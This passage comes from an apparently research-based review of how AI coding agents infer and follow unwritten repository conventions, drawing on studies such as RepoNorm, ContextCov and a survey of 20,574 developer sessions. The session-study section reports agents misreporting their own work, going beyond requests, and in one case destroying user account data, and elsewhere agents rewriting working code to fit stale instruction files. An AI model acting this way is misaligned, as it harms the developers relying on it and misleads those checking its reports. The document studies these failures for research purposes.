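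The choice of framework also made a large difference. Across three models, agents passed about 50% of assertions with Express, Koa and Flask, but only 25% with Django and 24% with FastAPI. Dente and colleagues attribute this to implicit conventions. For example, Django finds some parts of a program automatically by their location, while in Flask the programmer has to connect them explicitly. Those conventions can't be the whole explanation, because Hono is about as minimal as Express and had the lowest score, 18.5%. Hono needs an extra adapter to run in the study's environment, and models may have seen few examples of it.

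The experiment is useful as a control for the studies of real repositories. When an agent's patch breaks a convention in a real repository, the agent may have missed the rule or failed to apply it. In the experiment, the request stated every project rule, and performance still fell. Some failures in real repositories would therefore probably remain even if a context file listed every convention.

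It isn't a perfect control, because the agents still had to know the frameworks' own conventions, and level 3 required a harder program as well as a more orderly one. The study also had no matching tasks in which agents had to infer the same rules from code. The closest were 20 tasks in which agents restored features that the researchers had removed from existing servers. GPT-5.2 did best, passing all the tests in 55% of these tasks, but they were smaller, so we can't tell from the scores how much harder it is to infer a rule than to read it. Much stronger models have also come out since.

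### Many descriptions, few architectural rules

Architecture appears in 68% of the 2,303 context files in one survey that Ghimire and Damian cite, but most of this seems to be description, such as a list of folders. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* reports on 8,726 explicit instructions that told the agent to do something concrete. Only 152 of them (1.7%) concerned architecture, while 43% concerned implementation details.

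Developers do seem to consider architectural rules important. According to Ghimire and Damian, Cai and colleagues collected 7,310 rules for AI coding tools and surveyed 99 practitioners in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026). The practitioners rated architectural constraints as highly important, but the files held mostly low-level rules about workflow and formatting. Developers said they changed rules mainly to correct mistakes the AI had made, usually by adding a new prohibition. This makes the rules more likely to cover mistakes that are easy to see. Working this way, the shop's maintainers would add a rule about the spending page only after the refunds had exposed the problem, three months late.

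Cai and colleagues also examined 160 rule updates and found that the affected code followed the rules more often afterwards. That is encouraging, but developers who have just written a rule may also fix the code themselves.

Experiments on whether context files help agents complete tasks have had mixed results. Gloaguen and colleagues' *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026), which both *Do They Do as They Are Told?* and Ghimire and Damian summarise, found that files generated by a language model slightly lowered the share of tasks that agents solved, and files written by developers slightly raised it. Costs rose by about 20%. Overviews of the repository didn't help, but agents followed explicit instructions well and used tools named in the file far more often than other tools. Another study cited in *Do They Do as They Are Told?* associated context files with a 28.6% shorter running time and 16.6%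 fewer tokens, so the effect on cost is also unsettled.

Issue resolution rates are also a poor measure of how much context files help with architecture. In SWE-Shield, whether a patch passed the tests had almost no relation to whether it satisfied the design, so a context file could make patches fit the project much better without changing the pass rate.

### Do agents follow the files in real projects?

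*Do They Do as They Are Told?* looked for evidence of this in 6,541 commits by agents in 268 repositories. It matched each commit with the version of the context file in force at the time and found 6,552 instructions that a program could in principle check from the changed files. An instruction to run the linter isn't one of these, because the files don't show whether the agent ran it.

For each instruction, a small language model then wrote ten candidate checking scripts and ten pairs of made-up commits, each pair with one commit that followed the instruction and one that didn't. The researchers kept a script if it classified at least two pairs correctly and its results largely matched those of another script. This produced usable scripts for 63% of the instructions.

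Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but compliance split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and ones they essentially never followed. Compliance also varied by agent and by type of instruction.

Part of the split arises because there is little data per instruction. The median instruction applied to only three commits, and about a quarter applied to just one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The scripts also compared whole files before and after a commit, without recording which lines the agent had changed. If a file already broke the rule, a script could wrongly attribute the old violation to the agent, and Ghimire and Damian's results suggest that this could happen often with architectural rules. Many scripts could also overstate compliance, because they reported it whenever they found no violation, even if the instruction had little to do with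 the change. The researchers reduced this problem by testing each instruction only on commits that touched relevant types of file.

Long files also make full compliance unlikely. The context files in this study averaged 24 candidate instructions. An agent that followed each one 98% of the time would follow all 24 only 62% of the time, if all of them applied and its failures were independent. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of general instruction following, the average share of models that solved a task fell from 33.5% with one constraint to 21.7% with two and 13.7% with three. Every model did slightly better than independence would predict, because failures clustered in the harder tasks. A minor formatting rule adds to the load just as a rule about `data` does.

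### How the format of a description matters

In *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents*, Canedo (2026) varied the form of an architecture description but kept its content the same. Six models built a task-management server from five versions of the description. One was ordinary prose, and the others used diagrams, program code or formal descriptions of the service. The central rule was that the services for users, tasks, comments and so on must not call each other and must instead communicate by publishing events that other services could receive.

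Another model scored the results from 1 to 10. Each figure below is an average of three attempts.

| Model | Prose | Best other format | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.42 | 8.50 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 7.33 | 7.50 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.08 | 6.92 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.75 | 6.83 | 1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.83 | 6.92 | 1.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.58 | 7.25 | 1.67 |

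The weaker models gained more from a structured format. The clearest case was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implemented 33% of the required request addresses when given prose and all of them when given TypeScript interfaces, code that lists each function a service must provide. But the best format differed between models, and the TypeScript version gave Gemini 2.5 Pro its worst score, 4.50. Picking the best of four formats after seeing the results also exaggerates the gain.

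Ghimire and Damian cite this study as evidence that structured architecture descriptions help weaker models most. The study supports that claim about the format of a description, but it can't show that weaker models benefit most from having a description at all, because Canedo tested only Sonnet without one. Without a description, Sonnet's score fell from 8.42 to 5.08. The server worked and handled every request, but Sonnet didn't use events for communication between services in any of three attempts. This is unsurprising, since it started from an empty folder and nothing in the prompt suggested that design.

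One difficulty came up in every format. When a user comments on a task, the server has to notify the person assigned to it. The comment service has no record of who that is, and the rule forbids it to query the task service. In the best solutions, the part of the server that receives requests looked up the person and passed the name along. Some agents given the prose description broke the rule without saying so. Agents had to know the rule and also find a design that followed it and still delivered the feature.

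A program that inspected imports missed some of these violations. In 11 of the 90 attempts it found none, but the judging model gave a score of 5 or less for following the constraints. For example, some services received other services as inputs when the application started, so they could call those services without importing anything.

### Turning written rules into checks

*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) takes enforcement further by turning a whole context file into automatic checks. The tool first splits the file into individual rules and keeps the headings above each one. "Use pytest" under the headings "Backend" and "Testing" shouldn't apply to tests of the web page, so a language model rewrites it as a complete sentence that includes its scope. The model then sorts the rules into four groups, and a coding agent writes the checks.

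The examples below come from the instruction file of VS Code, Microsoft's editor. The counts are for the 12 Python projects Sharma tested the tool on.

| What the rule is about | Example | How the tool checks it | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | Never run `npm run compile` | A wrapper intercepts the command and blocks it | 296 |
| Patterns in code | No needless brackets around a single parameter | A program searches the parsed code | 241 |
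| Where code goes and what it imports | Files in `workbench` belong in one of four subfolders | A program inspects file paths and imports | 158 |
| Responsibilities | Don't use another component's storage keys | A language model reads the change and judges it | 93 |

The tool can compile a rule into a program if violations have a recognisable form, such as a forbidden command, a pattern of symbols or an import between two folders. It can't do this for the rule about storage keys, because somebody has to decide which component a key belongs to. For such rules, the tool only produces a warning for a person to review, since the model may be wrong. About 12% of the checks were warnings of this kind.

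Sharma ran the tool on 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench Lite, with an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could correct its work up to five times. With feedback from the checks, the share of patches that broke no rules rose from 67.0% to 88.3%, and the share of issues resolved rose slightly, from 53.0% to 57.3%. The remaining violations all concerned code patterns, not commands or architecture.

Some of the rise in compliance was to be expected, because the same checks gave the feedback and scored the result. The context files were also artificial. These projects' tasks predate coding agents, so a language model compiled the files from contributor guides and tool configurations, which tend to contain rules that somebody had already made precise. Sharma reports that compliance fell to 50.3% when the feedback came from a second language model instead of the checks. That figure is identical to the share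 of patches the second model judged acceptable, so the two measurements may have been mixed up.

The checks were fairly accurate. They raised 5,435 alarms on the existing code of the 12 projects, and reviewers judged 83% of a sample correct. This implies about 4,500 real violations in code that the projects had already accepted, which fits Ghimire and Damian's finding that rules are often broken from the start. ContextCov lets a project avoid most of these alarms by checking only new changes.

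The tool deliberately reads ambiguous rules strictly. Given "Use pnpm", it blocks three competing programs throughout the project, even if the rule's author meant only one folder. Sharma argues that wrongly blocking an agent is better than missing a violation, and that the block will prompt developers to write the exception down. In the web shop, given the line "Only `data` may query the database", the tool would block the spending page immediately. It would also block the next change to the stock report's queries, and a maintainer would have to add the exemption everyone had taken for granted.

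The language model would check the rule that only `data` may calculate what an order cost. With the rule written down, the model only has to recognise that the new page adds up prices, and doesn't have to search the project for a second calculation that does the same thing. But Sharma's compliance figures come from the executable checks, so they are much better evidence for the rule about queries than for this one.

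## Inferring conventions before the task starts: RepoNorm

ContextCov can enforce a rule only after somebody has written it down. RepoNorm, a tool by He and colleagues, tries to work out the rules itself. Before anyone sets a task, it searches a repository for norms and saves those it finds support for in files that any coding agent can read later. This makes it the most direct attempt so far to treat conventions as a specification to infer.

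### Two patches that passed every functional check

Jinja is a Python library that fills in templates for web pages. One task asked for a `case_sensitive` option on `groupby`, a function that sorts a list into groups within a template. An agent running Qwen 3.5 Flash added the option, wrote tests and updated the function's description, including a note on what had changed. The patch passed all 171 functional checks, but it lacked the entry that Jinja's contribution guide requires in `CHANGES.rst`, the project's changelog.

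Users need that entry. According to Jinja's *Changes*, `groupby` became case-insensitive by default when the real developers added this option, which could alter the output of existing templates.

The guide asks for the changelog entry and the note in the function's description in the same bullet point, so the agent may never have read the guide. It could have learned to add such notes from the code it was editing. In the copy of Jinja's filters that config-ninja includes in its documentation, the description of `groupby` has notes on changes in two earlier versions. The changelog is a separate file, and the agent had no reason to open it apart from the guide.

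In the Tiktoken patch from the first section, the rule the agent missed existed only as code. Some text contains surrogates, half-characters that have meaning only in pairs. Tiktoken's Rust encoder rejects such text, so the Python code around it catches the error, joins the pairs, replaces any leftover halves with a placeholder and tries again. The agent's new path, which encodes text in overlapping chunks, skips this repair, so it would fail on malformed text that the old path handles.

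A comment next to the repair explains its purpose but isn't worded as a rule. In the copy that GeneNetwork hosts, the developer calls the repair "a quick and dirty fixup" for "input we want to support". An agent has to infer that any other code path to the encoder needs the same repair.

### Rule, scope, condition and exception

RepoNorm stores each norm as the four items introduced earlier:

n = (r, s, c, e)

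The table's first row is an example from He and colleagues, based on the sentence "For new tests, use pytest." The other two rows put the Jinja and Tiktoken rules in the same form.

| Rule (r) | Scope (s) | Condition (c) | Exception (e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use pytest | `tests/**` | when adding new tests | none |
| Add an entry to `CHANGES.rst` | the whole project | when changing code | none known |
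| Repair malformed text and retry | `tiktoken/core.py` | when passing text to the Rust encoder | none known |

A norm's scope can differ from the location of its evidence. In tiktoken, for example, the repair is on one path, but the norm covers every path to the encoder.

A rule that is too broad can do damage. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) describes an instruction file that required agents to dispose of every disposable object (release its resources after use) but also prohibited them from disposing of a certain kind of web client, which other code still needed. The developers found the contradiction during a code review and narrowed the first rule to fix it.

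RepoNorm finds written rules by scanning documentation, configuration files and automated workflows. A language model extracts candidate norms with supporting quotations, and a program confirms that each quotation appears in the source. A second check tests whether the quotation supports the norm's scope and condition as well as the rule. For example, "For new tests, use pytest" wouldn't support a norm that existing tests must use pytest.

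### From two filters to a norm

Rules that exist only in code take more steps to infer. He et al. give the example of how Jinja's filters handle an empty list.

1. Observe. A model reads the code in small units and describes what each one does. The `first` filter catches one type of error and `random` catches another, but for an empty list both return Jinja's "undefined" value, which stands for a missing result.
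2. Propose a norm. Another model suggests that all filters that reduce a list to a single value return the undefined value when the list is empty.
3. List the relevant code. An ordinary program lists every function in the file that contains the filters, including any that might contradict the proposal.
4. Check each function. A model decides whether the function reduces a list to one value and, if so, what it returns for an empty list. `first`, `last`, `random`, `min` and `max` support the norm. `sum` and `join` contradict it, because `sum` normally returns zero and `join` returns an empty text.
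5. Narrow the scope. The norm now covers only filters that select one element from the list. `sum` and `join` fall outside it, and RepoNorm checks the revised version again.

The narrower scope makes sense because an empty list has a sum but no largest element. But narrowing the scope to exclude counterexamples could make almost any bad hypothesis appear to hold, so RepoNorm allows only one revision at this stage. It also checks whether the revised hypothesis is specific to the project and useful to a contributor.

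Step 3 is the main improvement over inferring conventions from what most of the code does. An agent that copies the nearest examples might see `first` and `random` and never open `sum`. RepoNorm also records how many of the listed functions it didn't inspect, because in a large project it can check only a sample.

RepoNorm tries to count decisions instead of files. `min` and `max` behave alike because they call the same helper function, which reflects a single decision, so RepoNorm doesn't count them as independent evidence for a convention. It treats pasted code the same way.

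By that standard, the Jinja norm has at most four independent examples. In the web shop's calculation, four examples raised the probability of a rule from 10% to only about 20%, but that assumed developers would choose the conventional option 80% of the time even without a rule. A Jinja filter given an empty list could return the undefined value, raise an error, or return nothing. If developers without a rule chose the undefined value half the time, four examples would raise the probability to 62%. RepoNorm relies on a model's judgment of the evidence and a fixed policy for accepting norms, rather than calculating such probabilities.

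The rule about `data` would suit this procedure well. A program could list every function that queries the shop's database, find the nightly stock report among the counterexamples, and narrow the rule's scope to request handlers. The rule that only `data` may calculate what an order cost would be harder to find, because RepoNorm builds its hypotheses from observations of existing code, and the evidence for this rule is that no second calculation exists.

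### Consulting the history and deciding

RepoNorm consults the project's version history only to answer a specific question about a candidate norm. For example, Jinja has a second set of filters for asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for data. RepoNorm could check whether developers kept the empty-list behavior when they moved these filters next to the ordinary ones. In one old change, they moved the asynchronous `first` and kept the undefined value, which supports applying the norm to both versions. The moved function and the change that moved it count as one piece of evidence.

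A model labels each change retrieved from the repository's history, for example as supporting the convention, contradicting it, or showing that developers have replaced it. RepoNorm doesn't accept or reject a convention on history alone. This protects against reviving old habits, but it also makes a migration hard to recognise early on, when most of the current code still follows the old convention.

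Each candidate then ends up in one of three groups.

| Decision | Reason | Example from Jinja |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | Current evidence supports the rule and its scope, and no conflict remains | Filters that select one element return the undefined value for an empty list |
| Review | The scope is doubtful or necessary evidence is missing | The same norm, extended to an asynchronous filter that RepoNorm hasn't checked |
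| Rejected | Current evidence contradicts the rule itself | `sum` must return the undefined value |

The model that examines a candidate at this point doesn't receive the earlier stage's overall conclusion, so it can't simply repeat it. It may suggest one more revision. For example, the norm may need to state that `last` works only on lists a program can read backwards.

By default, agents see only the accepted norms. RepoNorm groups these by the folders they apply to, lists the evidence for each, and marks each one as required, recommended or only observed in the code. The agent decides which ones to read.

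### Results on 121 tasks

He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 feature requests from six fairly small Python projects. They took the tasks from *CooperBench* (2026), which tests whether two agents can build different features in the same codebase without conflicts. In their version, a single agent builds each feature. With help from two language models, they compiled 160 norms, about eight of which apply to each task, and wrote automatic checks for them. They call the result RepoNormBench.

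Three lightweight models attempted every task under three conditions: without extra guidance, with general documentation generated by CodeWiki, and with RepoNorm's files. The paper reports relative gains of 32% to 45% for contribution norms, such as those for tests, changelogs, documentation and style. The table gives the absolute rates. Behavioral norms concern what the program does and how other code can use it.

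| Model | Norms | No guidance | CodeWiki | RepoNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | contribution | 33.8% | 34.8% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | behavioral | 96.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | all | 65.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | contribution | 32.2% | 29.3% | 43.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | behavioral | 94.8% | 93.0% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | all | 63.9% | 62.2% | 68.7% |
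| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | contribution | 25.3% | 25.6% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | behavioral | 87.6% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | all | 57.6% | 58.4% | 63.4% |

The 45% gain for DeepSeek is therefore a rise of about 15 percentage points, and its patches still broke half of the contribution norms that applied. Compliance with norms that the task description didn't state rose from 52.1% to 61.3% with DeepSeek, from 50.1% to 55.8% with Qwen and from 43.4% to 49.7% with Gemini.

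Compliance with behavioral norms hardly changed, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents already followed most of these norms, perhaps because breaking one often makes the feature fail. The Tiktoken repair involves a behavioral norm, so it belongs to this group. The clear gains were for omissions like Jinja's changelog entry, which a written rule already covered.

The study thus offers better evidence for collecting written rules than for inferring unwritten ones. He et al. didn't test the two parts of RepoNorm separately, so the inferred norms may have contributed little. None of their categories covers where business logic belongs.

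Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, got a similar gain from written rules alone. They extracted 823 rules from the documentation of 12 projects and tested four models on 500 tasks. When agents received only the address of the documentation and a prompt to look there, they followed about 57% of the rules that applied. Only 29% of runs tried to open the documentation, and 13% retrieved any rules from it. With all the rules in one local file, compliance rose to about 66%, while the share of issues resolved barely changed. Compliance rose most for rules about commits. It rose by less than two percentage points for rules about language and framework style, but the models already followed about 84% of those without the file.

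RepoNorm may also help agents build features that work, but the evidence is weak. DeepSeek passed all the functional tests on 83 tasks with RepoNorm and 72 without guidance. This was the largest difference from working without guidance, but chance could explain it. The p-value was 0.052, or 0.575 after correction for the study's 12 comparisons. Even with RepoNorm, only 10 of DeepSeek's 121 patches passed every functional test and followed every norm, compared with 4 without guidance.

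Preparing the norms took about nine minutes per project version, and agents can reuse them on every later task. Agents given the norms used 34% more tokens and 25% more time in total.

### One wrong norm in seven

GPT-6 Astra checked a sample of 300 accepted norms and judged 258 correct, a precision of 86%. Two people rechecked some of the norms, and where they agreed with each other, they agreed with the model about 90% of the time. The average project version had 142 accepted norms, so about 20 would be wrong. If an agent relied on five norms for a task, and errors were independent, there would be a 53% chance that at least one was wrong.

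Many of these errors may be harmless, because a norm counted as wrong if any of its fields was inaccurate. Others could do damage. Suppose RepoNorm had accepted its first hypothesis about Jinja, and someone then asked an agent for a filter that multiplies the numbers in a list. The product of an empty list is normally 1, just as its sum is 0, but the agent's filter would return the undefined value. The agent would probably also write a test that expected this result, so the test would pass.

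Agents tend to trust written rules over code. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code, and 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but still usually followed the file. OpenAI's coding agent Codex CLI changed existing code to fit the file in a quarter of its runs, and 17 of those 20 rewrites broke tests that had passed. An agent that did this with the false Jinja norm might "correct" `sum` and break templates that rely on getting zero.

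RepoNorm's norms may influence agents less than these instruction files do. Xu and Wu attribute the effect to the model receiving an instruction file as an instruction but code as tool output. An agent opens RepoNorm's pages with its ordinary file tools, so the norms also arrive as tool output.

A wrong written standard can be worse than none. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents chose the better of two ways to write something. They chose it 100% of the time with a correct written standard, 33% with only the code as a guide, and 0% with a standard that required the worse one.

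These figures allow a rough estimate of when an inferred list is worth having. If an agent follows every norm on the list, and each wrong norm makes it break a real one, it complies 86% of the time on whatever the list covers. That is far better than the 25% to 34% that agents managed unaided on contribution norms, but worse than their 88% to 96% on behavioral norms. By this estimate, RepoNorm should deliver a behavioral norm only if it is unusually sure of it or if agents tend to miss it, as with the Tiktoken repair. The estimate is too pessimistic when a wrong norm does no harm, and the small drops for DeepSeek and Qwen in the table could be due to chance.

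Agents could also check a convention before using it. GitHub (2026) built this check into its coding assistant, Copilot, which stores each convention it infers with the code locations that support it. The agent is supposed to open those locations before applying the convention. When GitHub planted false conventions that cited irrelevant or nonexistent code, the agents caught the contradictions in every test case.

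This wouldn't catch an inferred norm that some examples support but others contradict. The first Jinja hypothesis could cite `first` and `random`, which both return the undefined value. To find counterexamples such as `sum`, an agent would have to repeat part of RepoNorm's search.

Another safeguard is to instruct agents to follow the existing code whenever it disagrees with the documentation. In Xu and Wu's experiment, adding this instruction raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. It might stop an agent from "correcting" `sum`, but agents following it would also ignore a sound rule that older code still breaks, as in a migration.

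Agents are unlikely to clean up the list unprompted. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three instructions that had become wrong when developers moved files. Agents ran an outdated test command in 78 of 80 runs but never used an outdated code location that their tasks didn't require. They nearly always finished the task anyway, and they never repaired the instruction file. An outdated path fails when an agent tries it, but a false norm about empty lists produces no error, so it could go uncorrected for longer.

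Stricter acceptance would remove more false norms but also lose true ones. The accepted norms fully covered only 35 of the 160 norms in RepoNormBench and partly covered another 28, so an agent can't conclude that an unlisted rule doesn't exist. He and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol go through the candidates left for review and accept more of them.

| Norms in the list | Correct | Benchmark norms fully covered | Fully or partly covered |
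|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted by default | 86% | 22% | 39% |
| With extra candidates accepted by GPT-5.6 Sol | 75% | 53% | 78% |

The longer list covers more than twice as much, but the figures imply that about 30% of the added norms were wrong. The researchers didn't test how agents perform with the longer list. RepoNorm also has a web page where maintainers can accept or reject candidates. The shop's maintainers could settle the question about `data` in seconds. But the model accepted an average of about 300 extra norms per project version, so a person doing the same job would have to read at least that many candidates.

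## Developers correcting agents: 20,574 recorded sessions

Developers also tell agents about a project's rules by objecting to what an agent has done. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected such objections from 20,574 sessions of real work in 1,639 repositories. Some developers had saved their chat histories in public repositories, and others had agreed to publish their sessions. The sessions run from September 2024 to April 2026. In about 12,200, the agent worked inside a code editor such as Cursor, and in about 8,300 it ran from the command line, as Claude Code does.

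Tang and colleagues count a breakdown between developer and agent as a "misalignment" only if the developer visibly objected to something or corrected it. GPT-5.4 read each session as a whole, because an objection may make sense only in light of an earlier instruction. It described each misalignment and quoted the supporting messages.

The model's first pass produced 29,896 candidate episodes. In a second pass, it rejected 46% of them. Some concerned agent behaviour that the developer had never complained about. Others concerned failures that the log couldn't establish, such as not editing a file, when the log might have omitted the edit. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of that sample genuine.

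GPT-5.4 also labelled what went wrong in each episode and why. Its labels matched those of human experts 84% of the time for what went wrong and 72% for the cause. The experts initially agreed with each other on the cause in 65% of cases, so the figures for causes below are rough.

### What developers objected to

| What the agent did | All episodes | Code editors | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
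| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misread the project | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
| Ran a malformed command | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes had more than one label.

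In one case of a broken constraint, a developer wanted a minimal database change to let one column accept empty values, and the agent turned it into a full migration workflow. About 74% of the broken-constraint episodes had no more specific cause in the log than a failure to follow a clear instruction.

Tang and colleagues attribute another 4.91% to the agent's defaults. In one case, a developer had explicitly asked for minimal code, but the agent added checks for unusual inputs to a script whose data had already passed validation. The agent probably added them because such checks are often good practice. Even an unwritten convention can override a default if the pattern in the code is clear. In the task-manager experiments by Zhu and colleagues, when six handlers all followed the same convention, the agents almost always followed it instead of their default.

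Misread intent is closer to the problem of unwritten rules. One developer asked "could we paginate?" about a page of popular memes. The agent built infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down, and the developer then had to ask how to get to the next page. Gaps in the request like this one caused 44.10% of the misread-intent episodes, which is about 1,900 episodes, or 12% of all episodes.

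An agent can also understand the request but misread the project. In one session, a website failed to build because of warnings in certain source files. The agent replied that those files didn't exist in the current project and blamed old settings at Netlify, the company hosting the site. The developer ran the build again and got errors from the same files. Tang and colleagues attribute 41% of such episodes to agents acting before they had looked at enough of the project. These agents failed at the first of the five steps, finding the evidence.

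The boundary between stated and unstated constraints is less clear than the table suggests. In the paper's main example of a broken explicit constraint, a developer wanted users to be able to log in without a password. The agent's changes to the cloud configuration replaced the store of user accounts and destroyed existing data, and a later change would have deleted the store again. By then the developer had complained angrily, but in the quoted messages from before the first loss, the developer never tells the agent to keep the accounts. Tang and colleagues write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the loss was visible. Most people would have inferred it earlier.

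### Changes over time and self-correction

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per 100 developer messages fell by roughly 0.8 each month. Some of this decline may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which had fewer episodes throughout (5.1 per 100 messages, compared with 13.2 in code editors).

The share of complaints about faulty code, misread projects and going beyond the request fell, while the share about broken constraints and misreported work rose. Only the rise in broken constraints was statistically significant within both code editors and command-line tools. Misread intent had no significant trend in either.

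The share of episodes involving a broken constraint could have risen even if agents broke fewer constraints. For example, if episodes fell from 10 to 5 per 100 messages while that share rose from 30% to 40%, broken constraints would fall from 3 to 2 per 100 messages. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code, which tests can measure, more than respect for a developer's constraints, which is harder to measure. Developers may also have started giving agents more constraints.

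Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) ended with a visible resolution. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected, in 5.52% the developer took over, and in 2.99% (about 45 episodes) the agent corrected itself.

That last figure is a poor measure of how often agents catch their own mistakes. When an agent catches a problem before the developer does, the developer has nothing to object to, so the study's design mostly excludes such cases. The differences between types of mistake are more informative. Among resolved episodes that involved a malformed command, agents corrected themselves in about 20%, probably because a bad command usually produces an immediate error message, which the web shop's direct query does not.

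Agents' reports on their own work don't fill this gap. In 27.56% of the episodes where an agent misreported its work, it had also broken a constraint. For example, an agent would say it had met a requirement when the conversation showed it hadn't.

Sessions were more likely to include an episode when the previous session in the same repository had included one (51.9%, compared with 33.6% when it had not). Some projects are harder than others and some developers complain more, which could explain the whole difference. But a correction typed into a chat is often the first written statement of a convention, and the next session starts without it unless someone saves it.

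### Mistakes that nobody objected to

The session that produced the spending page would count as a success in this study, because nobody had a reason to object until refunds exposed the mistake long after the session ended.

A broken convention may go unrecorded because the developer doesn't know the rule or doesn't read the code closely enough to see the violation. A maintainer may also catch it in review, outside the chat, or the developer may fix it by hand without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that silent fixes are missing from their data, and they cite a study of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits. People discard code for many reasons, but many of these changes could be silent corrections.

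The second pass also removed some possible evidence. About 8.7% of the discarded candidates, or some 1,200, depended on facts about the project that the quoted messages didn't show, such as how its files were supposed to be organised. Removing them was sensible, since GPT-5.4 couldn't check those facts. But if an agent broke an unwritten architectural rule and the developer didn't complain, the case would look just like these.

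The 11.56% for misread projects is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misread a project's architecture. The finding that 90.50% of episodes wasted effort and reduced trust without damaging the system is also limited, because it covers only damage visible in the conversation, and architectural drift does most of its damage later. The sample also leaves out private company projects, where much long-lived code is kept.

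### Ask, follow or ignore?

Many of these episodes began with a request that left something unspecified. An agent that suspects an unwritten rule can follow it, ignore it or ask. The best choice depends on how likely the rule is to exist and how serious each possible mistake would be.

Earlier, twenty independent handlers made the rule about `data` 87% probable, while twenty copies of one template made it only 12% probable. Suppose that breaking a real rule costs 20, obeying a rule that doesn't exist costs 2, and asking costs 1. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. Suppose also that whoever answers is always right. If p is the probability that the rule is real, the expected costs are:

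follow = (1 − p) × 2

ignore = p × 20

ask = 1

| Probability of the rule | Follow | Ignore | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 0.26 | 17.4 | 1 | follow |
| 12% | 1.76 | 2.4 | 1 | ask |

Asking is worth an interruption when the rule has a 12% chance of existing, but not when it has an 87% chance, because asking would then save the agent from obeying a non-existent rule only 13% of the time. Under these assumptions, the agent should ignore the rule if its probability is below 5%, ask if it is between 5% and 50%, and follow the rule without asking if it is above 50%.

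Each row of the next table changes one cost and keeps the other two.

| Change | Best choice at 87% | Best choice at 12% |
|---|---|---|
| Asking costs 3, because nobody will answer until tomorrow | follow | follow |
| Asking costs 0.2, because a maintainer is already in the chat | ask | ask |
| Obeying a non-existent rule costs 10, because it means a lot of extra code | ask | ask |
| Breaking a real rule costs 5, because the code is a prototype | follow | ignore |

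An agent will often misjudge the probability that a rule is real, but some errors matter far more than others. Suppose it counts twenty pasted handlers as independent and puts the probability at 87% when it should be 12%. It then follows the rule when it should have asked, which raises its expected loss by 0.76. If the probability should be 87% but the agent dismisses the rule as a coincidence and ignores it, the expected loss is 17.4, compared with 0.26 for following it. When breaking a rule does a lot of harm, it is therefore more important to avoid dismissing a rule that is probably real.

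People's answers can also be wrong. At 12%, asking stops being the best choice if more than about 18% of answers are wrong. That could easily happen if the agent asks someone who doesn't maintain the code, or if the maintainers disagree, as METR's results suggest they sometimes do.

The burden of asking also varies. One question may take a minute, but a developer who gets fifteen per task will stop reading them carefully. Some developers in Tang and colleagues' sessions had told their agents to stop asking for confirmation, and complained when they kept asking. But an answer saved in a context file can serve many later tasks. Even at 87%, asking once is less of a burden than following the rule unasked if at least four tasks will depend on the answer (4 × 0.26 = 1.04).

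The agent can often avoid the choice by following the suspected rule and noting the assumption in the patch description. For the spending page, it could fetch the orders through `data` and say in the description that it did so because the other handlers do. The page works whether or not the rule exists, and a maintainer can correct the assumption during review without answering a question first. This works less well when following the rule takes a lot of code that someone would later have to undo.

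None of this helps an agent that never suspects a rule, like the one in the document-search task.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic want their models to do

In their published documents on model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both ask models to take unstated intent into account. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, and to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards. Unwritten architectural conventions are a good example of such standards.

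OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection covers how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Models should also follow relevant social and professional norms under the Spec.

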